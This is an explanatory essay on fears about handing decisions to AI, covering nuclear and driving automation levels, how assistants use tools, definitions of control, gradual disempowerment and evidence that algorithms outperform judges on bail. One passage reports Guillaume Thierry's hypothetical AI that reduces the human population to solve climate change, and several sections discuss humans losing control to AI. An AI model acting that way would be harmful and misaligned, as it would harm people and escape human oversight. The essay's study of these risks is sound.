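# Fears of AI Making Decisions for Organisations, from Digital Assistants to Driving and Nuclear Plants

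## What it means to hand a decision to a machine

Companies, public offices and individuals increasingly let software make choices that a person used to make. Cars steer themselves along motorways, programs sort job applications and benefit claims, phone assistants answer messages, and the nuclear industry has shown interest in using artificial intelligence (AI) to help run its plants. AI has widened the range of these choices because it lets software handle many tasks that nobody managed to write instructions for. Many people fear that humans will lose control of important decisions. One common answer is that machines should decide wherever they do it better than people. Another is that the limit on machine decisions should depend on the stakes.

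In this debate, delegation means letting a system make a choice that a person or organisation would otherwise make, while that person or organisation keeps the authority to grant or withdraw that power. Using a pocket calculator does not count, because it takes over the arithmetic but not a decision. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility, which raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome.

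Tomašev and his co-authors also list properties of a task that affect how freely one should delegate it, including how bad a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, and whether anyone can undo it. Delegation is routine when errors are small, noticed in time and easy to undo. It is high-stakes when errors can cause serious harm or nobody can check or undo them in time. In their example, drafting an email is reversible but sending it to someone outside the organisation is not. The same assistant may do both within a few seconds, so the distinction applies to each choice rather than to the machine as a whole.

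### Four things a machine may do

Suppose a supermarket must decide each evening how much milk to order. Software can supply information by showing the manager today's sales and what is left on the shelves. It can recommend by proposing 400 litres and leaving the manager to place the order. It can decide under supervision by placing the order itself, while the manager has until midnight to cancel. Or it can decide alone, placing the order without anyone checking it.

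Strictly speaking, the manager delegates the decision only in the last two cases. But a manager who accepts every recommendation without thinking has done much the same in practice.

### Automation and autonomy

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, defines automation in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 as a system that acts on a specific task according to rules fixed in advance. For example, someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees, and the heating comes on when the room gets colder. The NRC's own example is the equipment that shuts a reactor down when a measurement passes a set limit.

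The NRC defines an autonomous system as one in which training an algorithm on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. Autonomy is therefore the ability to respond to situations for which nobody supplied a fixed rule. A delivery robot that plans its own route along a crowded pavement has some autonomy, because no engineer wrote a rule for a pushchair parked beside a skip. Like a thermostat, an old satnav that computes the shortest path over a stored map lacks autonomy, because its designers specified the method in full. AI does not always make a system autonomous, and the NRC notes that many AI tools support a human decision without replacing it.

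Ordinary software and learned systems differ in where their rules come from. In ordinary software a programmer writes each instruction, and an engineer who wants to know what happens at 19.9 degrees can read the line that covers it. A learned system is built from a large number of examples. A training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs match the examples well enough. The result is a rule that nobody wrote and that engineers cannot simply read. Testers can measure how often the system errs on cases like those in the data, but they cannot list in advance the cases it will get wrong, and it may answer an unfamiliar case wrongly without warning. Conditions also change after testing ends. The NRC's list of technical matters to examine includes data drift, in which the data a system receives in use become different from the data it learned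 from. Written rules fail too, often because their author forgot a case, but a careful reviewer has a fair chance of finding the omission.

Engineers do not agree on this vocabulary. SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace and vehicle industries, rejects the word "autonomous" for cars. One reason, given in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is that autonomy in law means self-government, whereas even the most advanced driving system runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands. SAE therefore uses "driving automation" even for a car that needs no driver. The objection is fair, but without the NRC's distinction the thermostat and the pavement robot would fall into the same class, even though the robot's kind of behaviour is what worries people.

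### The NRC's levels

The NRC sorts possible uses of AI in nuclear plants into five levels, which it calls notional.

| Level | Name | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI not used | People and conventional equipment |
| 1 | Insight | People, with AI help on matters that do not affect plant safety, security or control |
| 2 | Collaboration | People, who vet and carry out AI recommendations that could affect safety, security or control |
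| 3 | Operation | The machine, which decides and acts while a person oversees it |
| 4 | Fully autonomous | The machine, with no reliance on human intervention or oversight |

Levels 1 to 4 roughly match the four roles in the supermarket, but the step from Level 1 to Level 2 depends on what the decision is about as well as who makes it. The NRC puts the automation of business processes at Level 1, so software that handled a plant's routine purchase orders would seem to belong there even if nobody checked each order.

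The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects that AI systems with higher levels of autonomy may need closer scrutiny, because they rely less on people. A 2024 joint paper by the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators also considered the consequences of a failure, according to *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines* in Nuclear Engineering International.

### The driving levels

SAE's scale for cars, first issued in 2014, has six levels, based on who does each of the jobs involved in driving. The first job is steering and managing speed. The second is watching the road and responding to what appears on it. The third, which SAE calls the fallback, is dealing with the situation when the system fails or reaches the edge of the conditions its makers designed it for.

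| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No set limits |
| 1 | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | Person, on request | Limited conditions |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typically skilled human could drive |

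Responsibility for driving passes from person to system in two steps. At Level 2, or supervised driving, the car steers and brakes, but a human must watch the road and remains responsible. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) put Tesla's Autopilot in this class. At Level 3, the system takes over watching the road. Driverless operation begins at Level 4, where the system also provides the fallback, so anyone in the car is a passenger and is not expected to take over. Božović's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (2026) uses the robotaxi company Waymo as the standard example of Level 4. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, Honda sold the first Level 3 car in 2021, and no system had reached Level 5 at the start of 2026.

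Level 3 is awkward because the person may stop watching the road but must remain available to drive. SAE International (2021) states this duty in its consumer chart: "When the feature requests, you must drive." Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car still has the role of fallback and is failing to perform it. SAE revised the standard in September 2026 to try to make such duties easier to understand. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026) describes Level 3 as needing human driving after an alert or an evident malfunction, and Level 4 as not needing human driving to mitigate risk.

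An SAE level records who is supposed to do what, not how well the system drives. SAE states that no test can determine a feature's level, because the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do, and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. Shuttles on enclosed airport tracks have run at Level 4 for decades because a fenced track with no other traffic is easy to handle. A Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather has a much harder task.

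SAE also calls its levels technical rather than legal, but governments can base laws on them, as China is doing. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes a crash in October 2025 on an expressway in Jiangxi Province. A Changan car in assisted mode failed to detect a broken-down semi-trailer in its lane and ran into the back of it, killing a family of three. The driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. Official investigators named the driver's over-reliance on the system and distraction as the primary causes. This fits SAE's scheme, in which a driver who neglects the road is still the driver, and carmakers have often used the same reasoning to exempt themselves from blame. Under mandatory standards that China released in 2026, carmakers will bear some legal responsibility for systems at Levels 3 and 4.

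The numbers on the two scales do not correspond. At the NRC's Level 3, a machine decides while a person oversees it. This is closer to SAE's Level 2 than to its Level 3, where the person need not watch until the car signals them to take over.

### How an assistant acts

A digital assistant is software that takes requests in ordinary language. Newer assistants, which developers call AI agents, also carry out those requests. They are built around a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text should come next. On its own, the model can only write. It can act because developers place it inside a program with tools for tasks such as searching a mailbox, reading a calendar, opening a file or making a payment.

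The program sends the model the user's request and a description of each tool. If the model's reply names a tool and fills in the details in an agreed format, the program runs that tool and returns the result to the model as more text. The model writes the next step, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

Suppose someone asks an assistant to move a dental appointment to next week. The assistant checks the calendar, finds a free hour on Tuesday and writes to the surgery. Along the way it makes several small decisions for the user, such as letting the appointment take priority over a gym class and choosing how much to tell the surgery about the reason. Tomašev and his co-authors describe requests as fine-grained or coarse-grained. A coarse-grained request is vaguer and leaves the agent to break the task into parts, so it hands over more of these choices.

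How much the assistant may do on its own depends largely on the surrounding program. Developers can let it search the calendar freely but require the user's approval before it sends or pays for anything. They can also remove that requirement without changing the model.

### Control

People who worry about losing control to AI often don't define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of the research literature and defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, influence over things is not enough, since a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry even after a good harvest. People can be in control without directing a machine's every move. They can also lose control without any machine gaining it, if AI disrupts something they depended on.

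Chin and colleagues set out several conditions for control. Whoever is in control must be able to set and reset goals, and needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do about it and intervening. There must also be enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and the parts of the system must not work against each other. When someone hands a decision to a machine, keeping control mostly means being able to choose the goal, intervene and take the decision back. Human oversight, meaning a person's duty and ability to watch a system and to correct or stop it, covers intervening and part of taking the decision back, but an overseer can do the job perfectly without having any say in the goal.

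Control also comes in degrees, and it depends on who has it and over what. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't choose the lane but can choose the destination. SAE leaves the destination and timing of the trip outside the driving task at every level of automation, including Level 5. Up to Level 3, the system must disengage at once when the user asks. At Levels 4 and 5, it may delay until it has brought the car to a safe state or a driver has taken over. Handing the wheel to an unprepared passenger at motorway speed could be worse than refusing, so there is a good safety reason for the delay, but the passenger still loses a little control.

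A person who approves a machine's decisions may have little control over them. Suppose a clerk in a large company's accounts office uses software that recommends paying or rejecting each invoice, and no recommendation takes effect until the clerk clicks. The clerk receives 480 invoices in an eight-hour day, which leaves one minute for each, and the screen shows the amount and the recommendation but not the reasons. Overruling the software requires a form that takes ten minutes to fill in. The software's supplier settled what counts as a suspicious invoice when it chose the training data, and the company has since let go the staff who used to check invoices by hand.

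The clerk approves every output but controls very little. Somebody else chose the goal, intervening is possible on paper but takes as much time as ten invoices, and the company could not easily take the work back because nobody is left to do it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can weaken the clerk's control further. Tomašev and his co-authors ask how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. An office that has never asked this may have a human in the process but little oversight. The NRC's description of Level 2 would fit a nuclear plant that handled safety recommendations this way, and it would also fit one where an engineer spent a whole morning on each recommendation.

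## The fear that delegation erodes human control

Many people who fear AI delegation think a whole society could lose control as the invoice clerk did, without anybody planning it.

Guillaume Thierry, a cognitive neuroscientist, fears a more violent outcome. In an essay on Bangor University's website, he suggests that an AI with executive power and orders to solve climate change might begin by reducing the human population. He was relaxed about AI for years because he thought of it as an adviser, but changed his mind when he considered AI that could carry out its own advice. Today's software can tell a homeowner how to build a conservatory, and a later version might hire the contractors and pay them from the homeowner's budget. Thierry imagines the same step in company accounts, medicine and air traffic control. He says he can hardly think of "anything more terrifying than an AI that can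 make decisions" and act on them, because AI has no emotions and so no aversion to causing harm.

Paul Saffo, a Silicon Valley forecaster, worries more about AI's owners. In Pew Research Center's *Expert essays on human agency and digital life*, he argues that AI will always work for someone other than the user. He points to ride-hailing companies, whose algorithms could serve riders and drivers but instead calculate how far fares can rise before customers walk away. He expects the people who manage AI to leave everyone else "just enough agency to keep you from noticing your captivity."

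A less dramatic version of this fear is that people lose control through ordinary uses of AI, without a dangerous machine or a scheming owner. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide*, people are giving up their own judgment "unsuspectingly yet willingly" through uses such as software that helps assess job applicants. This version is the hardest to guard against because there is no culprit to stop. It is the clerk's case on a larger scale.

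### Wiener, Joy and the Asilomar principle

Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that people can always step in and change a machine's course because nothing comes out of it except what they put in. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It rated each possible move on factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, and gave each factor a weight. From time to time it stopped playing and used the record of past games to work out which weights went best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors but could not foresee the tactics.

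Wiener allowed that people might in principle understand any machine eventually, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A driver who reacts slowly may hit the wall before reacting. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because they cannot sense their body's position. Similarly, an operator may have a working off switch but not know when to press it. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

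The bottle factory fails because its goal is wrong and people find out too late, even though nothing in it happens very fast. Speed would do little harm if the goal were right, and people watching a slow machine would have time to correct a wrong goal. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started should be "quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they want. He thought war was the worst case. Nobody could train a learning machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use war games, and if the rules of the game were slightly wrong, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

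Forty years later the fear reached a wide audience through "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in Wired (2000) by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Its passage on dependence quotes the manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose mail bombs killed three people. Kaczynski thought humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that refusing their decisions would no longer be a real option. He did not expect people to hand over power on purpose, or machines to seize it. Kilty (2000), in *Bill Joy's Fears*, complained that Joy had found his own concerns well expressed by such a document, and also disputed the drift itself. Kaczynski's crimes have no bearing on whether the drift can happen. His concern also differs from Wiener's, which was that an operator could not stop a machine in time, because Kaczynski's society has time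 to stop the machines but depends on them too much to do so.

In 2017 a group of AI researchers and others agreed on the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, including one that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions" to AI systems, in pursuit of goals that humans have chosen. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, asked several experts what this meant. The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene found it hard to say what would break the rule, since some human has in a sense delegated every decision an AI system makes. He took the principle to mean that people should decide consciously which decisions to delegate. On this reading, someone directing a walking robot need not choose where each foot lands, so long as they have agreed to leave that to the robot.

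Greene thought open-ended tasks were much harder. An employee who is told to fix a problem already knows not to break the law or spend all the company's money, but a machine may not. "How do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" he asked. The drift that Kaczynski described raises another difficulty for the principle. People hand over each decision deliberately, so an organisation could follow the principle at every step and still end up dependent.

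### How small handovers could add up

Put together, these worries make an argument with five steps:

1. Each handover makes sense on its own, because the software does that task better or more cheaply.
2. Those who delegate more gain an advantage, and their competitors have to follow.
3. The decisions become too fast and too complex for people to check.
4. The people who used to make them leave or forget how, and authority moves to the system.
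5. Everyone ends up somewhere that nobody chose, and going back costs too much.

Suppose a supermarket chain lets software order its milk. The software wastes less than the manager did, so the chain lets it order bread as well, and later set prices. A rival's software changes prices every few minutes, and managers who must approve each change cannot keep up, so the chain stops requiring approval. Ten years later, nobody at head office has ever set a price by hand. If the directors dislike what the software charges for baby formula in poor districts, they can ask the supplier to adjust it, but they cannot run the shops without the software.

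Handing over tasks can be harmless in each case but harmful in total. A single accounts office can safely stop training people to check invoices, because it can hire trained people from elsewhere. If every office does the same, there is nobody left to hire, even though each office judged its own case correctly. Still, many handovers end well. Most people, for example, gave up long division without losing control of anything that mattered to them.

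The argument depends heavily on competition, which varies in strength. Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future, another of the essayists for Pew Research Center, sees speed as the main advantage of machine decisions. Where moving first brings an overwhelming advantage, he expects AI to take charge with less and less human guidance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risk experts, describes a similar trap among AI developers. A company that slows down for safety bears the loss itself, while the benefit goes to society at large. Trading firms race each other in this way, but benefits offices do not, even when they are short of money. Competition also gives companies a reason to delegate carefully. A chain whose software orders too much milk loses money and notices within days, but it may never notice harm to somebody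 else.

The claim about checking is strongest for the fastest machines. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher at the University of Louisville, told Conn that people are too slow to respond to events in automated trading and cannot keep thousands of variables in mind. He added that people do not mind machine decisions that match what they would have chosen with enough data and time, and want to step in only when the machine's choice differs from theirs. Nobody knows how to identify those cases in advance, so an overseer would have to redo every decision to find the few that needed changing.

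Many decisions are fast only because somebody chose to make them fast. A benefit claim, for example, can wait until morning. Stock exchanges give people time to respond by automatically halting trading when prices fall too far. If an organisation can tolerate a slower decision, then removing the human check was a choice, which it can reverse while it still has staff who know the work. Whether people lose skills when they delegate is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between tasks.

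### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from single organisations to whole societies, and its subtitle refers to existential risk from "incremental" AI development. As Saeri and colleagues summarise it, power is spread out today partly because economies, states and cultures need human labour, thinking and consent. Employers need workers, so a strike hurts them. Sellers need customers, and governments need voters. If AI takes over the work in each of these areas, these checks on power may weaken even if nobody repeals any rights.

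A country could draw almost all its tax revenue from automated companies and staff its police and civil service mostly with machines. Even if it still held elections, its rulers would have less to fear from unhappy citizens, who could not stop the factories or offices by refusing to work. This could happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. Chin and colleagues allowed for this kind of loss when they observed that people can lose control without any machine gaining it.

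Saffo's point about owners suggests an objection to this fear. If AI always works for someone, humans remain in control, and the problem is the old one of a few people with too much power. Someone who holds the fear can reply that this is little comfort to everybody else. Russ White, who also wrote for Pew Research Center, feared that humans could lose the ability to make decisions and end up living under a much smaller group. The owners might not be free either, since an owner who keeps overruling the software could lose out to rivals who don't.

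Another objection is that political rights do not depend on economic usefulness. Pensioners produce little, yet they vote, and governments court them. But pensioners live in states that still need most of their other citizens. Countries that live off oil offer a rough comparison, because their governments need less from taxpayers. Several are autocracies, while Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast the need for people's work, but that weak ones may not become strong without it. The comparison is limited evidence, because nobody has observed a modern state that could do without most of its population's labour.

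Some people would welcome the change. Marcus Foth told Pew Research Center that, given the state of the planet, it would be good if the humans now in control no longer had it by 2035. Cascio described a society that is content to let machines make its important decisions because humans are bad at complex and long-term choices. He did not think this advisable with the systems available then. Even with better systems, the arrangement is safe only if people can take the decisions back when the machines start to perform badly, and according to the disempowerment argument, they will gradually lose this ability.

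The argument is still a forecast, based on plausible mechanisms and little direct evidence. If it is right, making each AI system obey its user would not solve the problem, because obedient systems could still replace the people whose cooperation used to matter. Saeri and colleagues think technical safeguards on AI models cannot resolve such pressures, which they see as a matter for competition policy, labour protection and government.

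### What machines already control

Yampolskiy told Conn in 2017 that "in many ways we have already surrendered control to machines." He said that AIs made over 85% of all stock trades and controlled power plants, nuclear reactors, the electric grid, traffic light coordination and, in some cases, military nuclear response, which he called the "dead hand".

Yampolskiy calls all of these systems AIs. In the NRC's terms, most of them are automation, because engineers wrote the rules in advance. Traffic lights generally run on timers, or on sensors and formulas that lengthen a green light when cars are waiting, though some cities have tried learned control. On the electric grid, protective relays cut off a faulty line within a fraction of a second, and other controllers adjust generators to keep the supply steady. Both follow written rules while human operators watch from control rooms. Learned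 models help forecast demand. In power plants, the ordinary controllers and the equipment that shuts down a reactor both work like a thermostat. The "dead hand" is a Cold War Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had destroyed the country's leaders, and public accounts describe fixed conditions and a human crew. Wiener suspected in 1960 that machines of a "non-learning character" had a place in nuclear war.

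Many stock trading programs follow written instructions, for instance to split a large order into small ones so that it does not move the price, while others use learned models to predict prices. The 85% figure, for which Yampolskiy gave no source, also combines decisions about what to trade with decisions about how to carry out the trade. For example, a pension fund's managers may decide to sell a holding and leave only the timing and size of each sale to a program.

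So the list is poor evidence that learned systems were running critical infrastructure in 2017, but it does show that people accept machines that act too fast for anyone to supervise in the moment. Engineers can check a relay's rule before installing it. They can't check a learned system as well in advance, and at high speed there may be no other check. The fear is therefore better founded where learned systems replace written rules in fast processes.

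### Who shares the fear

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gives the most detailed picture of expert opinion. In a Delphi study, panel members answer questions in rounds, and between rounds they see one another's answers and reasons and may change their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 risks. For most questions, they rated only the risks they knew about.

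One risk was "loss of human agency and autonomy". The definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. Possible results include people feeling disempowered, losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or becoming "cognitively enfeebled". This is broader than loss of control, since a person may feel powerless while still having a real say, and people also lose their say without feeling powerless.

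Loss of human agency was not among the top five risks for severity, or among the five that experts most often picked as a top concern. Assuming that governments and organisations make sensible, affordable efforts to reduce the risks, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 above 10% for five of the 24 risks and between 5% and 10% for the rest, including loss of agency. Catastrophic harm here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

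The middling rank is partly due to the study's design. Saeri and colleagues warn that their scale may suit sudden harms better than slow social change. Their categories also divide the fear among several risks. Saffo's worry about owners belongs under "power centralization", which experts ranked in the top five for severity and gave an 18% chance of causing catastrophe if nobody takes new precautions. "Overreliance" is another category, and it ranked eighth among top concerns but only twentieth for severity. One expert chose loss of agency because they thought others would neglect it, and predicted that people would come to depend too heavily on millions of interacting AI agents to switch them off. The percentages are beliefs rather than measured frequencies, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues.

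Large companies rarely mention loss of human agency as a risk of AI. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents of 200 of the world's largest companies. Among the top 100, 41% acknowledged the risk of discrimination by AI and 4% acknowledged loss of human agency. Among the top 1,000, an estimated 0.4% acknowledged loss of human agency. A company may manage a risk without writing about it, so outsiders cannot tell from these documents whether most large companies have considered this one at all.

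Public polls often cover something slightly different. The Future of Life Institute, which published Conn's article and campaigns on AI risk, reported in October 2025 that three quarters of US adults wanted strong regulation of AI development. Someone could hold that view about governing AI companies and still be happy to let software choose a route or a mortgage.

A survey commissioned by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and published in 2017 came closer to delegation because it asked about particular uses. Rodriguez reports in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing* that Britons worried more about household robots and self-driving cars than about software that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. Their main fear was that a robot would physically hurt them. The comparison with medicine may be unfair, because participants had heard about a striking success in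 breast cancer diagnosis, which Julia Powles of Cornell thought had made them too confident. Alison Powell of the London School of Economics blamed the way companies present new technology as personal, which makes risks to society harder to see. People can see a household robot, but they may never learn that a program's advice led to extra patrols on their street.

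## The case for letting machines decide where they do better

People who want machines to decide more compare a machine's mistakes with the decisions people actually make, many of which are hurried or unfair, rather than with the careful human decision often used in warnings about losing control. One of their main examples is bail in the United States, where a judge looks at the file after an arrest and decides whether the defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail.

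Roughly 450,000 Americans are in jail awaiting trial on any given day, mostly because they have not posted bail, according to Gupta, Hansman and Frenchman (2016), in *The Heavy Costs of High Bail*. They studied Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, where chance decides which judge a defendant sees and some judges demand money more often than others. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants, so the researchers could attribute later differences to bail. Money bail made a conviction 12% more likely and raised reoffending by 6% to 9%. In New York City, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found that two thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants came from the release decisions, not from differences in risk.

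Human judgement harms people too. If a machine makes fewer harmful mistakes than the person it would replace, keeping the person in charge causes preventable harm, and whoever insists on it owes the victims a justification. Supporters of driverless cars make this argument using crash statistics.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954, well before modern AI, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of forecasting what a person will do: clinical prediction, in which an expert studies the facts and forms a judgement, and statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts in a fixed way. He reviewed 20 studies on matters such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey recount in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015).

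Grove and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies of human health and behaviour. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the experts. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties. In those cases the formula may still be the better choice because it is cheaper, but that is a weaker reason to take a decision away from a person.

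A formula with a handful of inputs can match an expert who knows far more. One explanation, from Kuncel (2013), is that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining several pieces of it into one decision. An admissions officer may notice that an applicant's essay is unusually thoughtful but give that a lot of weight on Monday and very little on Thursday, while a formula gives it the same weight every time.

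Inconsistency alone can make forecasts much less accurate. Suppose a formula's forecasts have a correlation of 0.50 with how students turn out, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The officer uses the same weights on average, but their judgement also varies at random, by as much as the formula's forecasts vary between applicants. Because this random variation carries no information, the officer's correlation falls to 0.50 × √½, or about 0.35. The officer would need a good deal of extra knowledge to match the formula.

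Experts do know things that a formula leaves out, and sometimes that knowledge is decisive. Meehl's example was a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. But experts who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to see such exceptions too often, and they seldom learn promptly and fully how their forecasts turned out.

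According to *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, algorithms do not necessarily beat people where uncertainty is deep. Complexity does not guarantee accuracy either. COMPAS, a commercial risk score, uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and American courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants. *Psychological AI* reports that it predicts no more accurately than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

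### The bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared a machine-learning algorithm with judges, using records from a large set of bail cases heard in New York City from 2008 to 2013. The algorithm builds many small decision trees, each a short series of questions about a case. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and the sum of their answers gives a risk. The algorithm used only information that the judge also had at the hearing. It mainly predicted failure to appear in court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

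Kleinberg and colleagues turned these predictions into decisions by jailing the highest-risk defendants first. In their simulation, jailing as many people as the judges did would cut crime by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, a court could keep crime at the same level and jail up to 41.9% fewer people. "Crime" in these figures mainly means missed court dates, but every category of crime also fell in the simulation, including violent crime. They also found that a court could make these gains while reducing racial disparities.

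Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge may see things that are not in the file, such as a mother who promises in court to drive her son to his trial. If judges release young men with long records only when they have seen something reassuring, the released ones will mostly behave well. An algorithm trained on them could wrongly rate all young men with long records as safe.

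The researchers could address this because chance largely decided which judge heard a case in New York, as in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 70. The researchers start with the 90 and use the algorithm to pick the 20 riskiest for jail. The other 70 were in fact released, so the researchers can count their missed court dates instead of guessing. If they missed fewer than the strict judges' 70, the algorithm chose better than the strict judges.

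This check can show what happens when a court jails more people than the lenient judges did, but not what happens when it releases people whom no judge would release. The figures of 24.7% and 41.9% also cover defendants whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files. There is good evidence that the algorithm ranked defendants better than judges did, but the size of the gain is less certain.

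Later work supports the claim that judges misjudge risk. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct, as Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* reports. That estimate is still consistent with most judges making no such mistakes.

Some errors may come from fear of blame. A judge may read in the newspaper that someone they released has committed a violent crime, but never finds out that someone they jailed was harmless. Albright (2024) compared cases in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright thinks the recommendations protected judges from blame if things went wrong. If so, part of the strictness in human bail decisions protects judges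 rather than the public, though it is less reassuring that judges became more lenient because they could blame the software.

### When people reject the better forecaster

A better formula only helps if people use it. Dietvorst and colleagues ran five experiments on people's refusal to do so. In one, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done, using eight facts about each student. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw how each turned out. Others made 15 predictions themselves, did both, or had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

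The model missed a student's true rank by about 22 places out of 100, while participants missed by about 27. In a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, participants' average error was nearly twice the model's. Yet people who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it outperform them. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, and they were among the least likely to choose it. In the smaller airline experiment, however, the effect among people who had seen the model do better was weak enough that it could have been chance.

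Participants who had not seen the model perform had more confidence in it than in the human forecasts, so they did not simply dislike machines. Participants lost confidence in the model when they saw it err, whereas seeing human errors had little consistent effect. The threat of replacement may also matter, because people were more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts instead of their own.

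Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. That is encouraging for anyone who wants people to accept algorithms, but it also shows that very little control may be enough to make people feel in charge.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite tendency in *Algorithm appreciation*, concluding that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They think that resistance depends heavily on context, is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it. Another 2025 review covered more than 160 studies, according to MIT Sloan. Its co-author Jackson Lu says in MIT's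 *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for a personal touch. For instance, they may welcome its sales forecasts but be warier of it as a therapist.

Experiments with current AI also complicate the 2015 result. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, showed 900 people identical runs of successes and failures, attributed to an AI model such as ChatGPT, a human forecaster or dice. Past success raised expectations most for the human, less for the AI and least for the dice. Participants then learned that they had done well or badly, and chose between AI and human forecasts for a final round. Bad news did not drive them away from AI any more than from humans. Unlike in the earlier test, participants did not compare the size of the AI's errors with their own.

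People can also trust AI too much. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes an experiment in which 450 people solved puzzles with an assistant that sometimes gave faulty advice. They rejected only 20% of the faulty advice, or 42% when they were given a cash bonus and instant feedback. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, concludes that people are neither generally averse to AI nor generally fond of it. People's willingness to use a system is therefore poor evidence of how good it is.

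### Where the argument is weaker

A formula can use only what somebody recorded. Court records show that a defendant missed a hearing, but perhaps not whether he fled the state or lacked the bus fare. Defenders of formulas can reply that the judge works from the same file, and that people can inspect and change a formula's written target but not a judge's hunch. This reply is good where the missing facts are easy to collect, but weaker where nobody records the harm, such as when a jailed mother loses her job. A judge may take that into account, but a formula that ranks people by missed hearings will leave it out until someone adds it.

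A formula can also become outdated when conditions change. In January 2020 New York began releasing most people charged with nonviolent offences without bail, whatever their predicted risk, which made risk scores largely obsolete for them, according to Yale Scientific. A formula built on cases from 2008 to 2013 would also have faced a different mix of defendants afterwards. Judges have outdated habits too, and engineers can retrain a formula, but they must wait months for new outcomes, while a judge can read a new law immediately.

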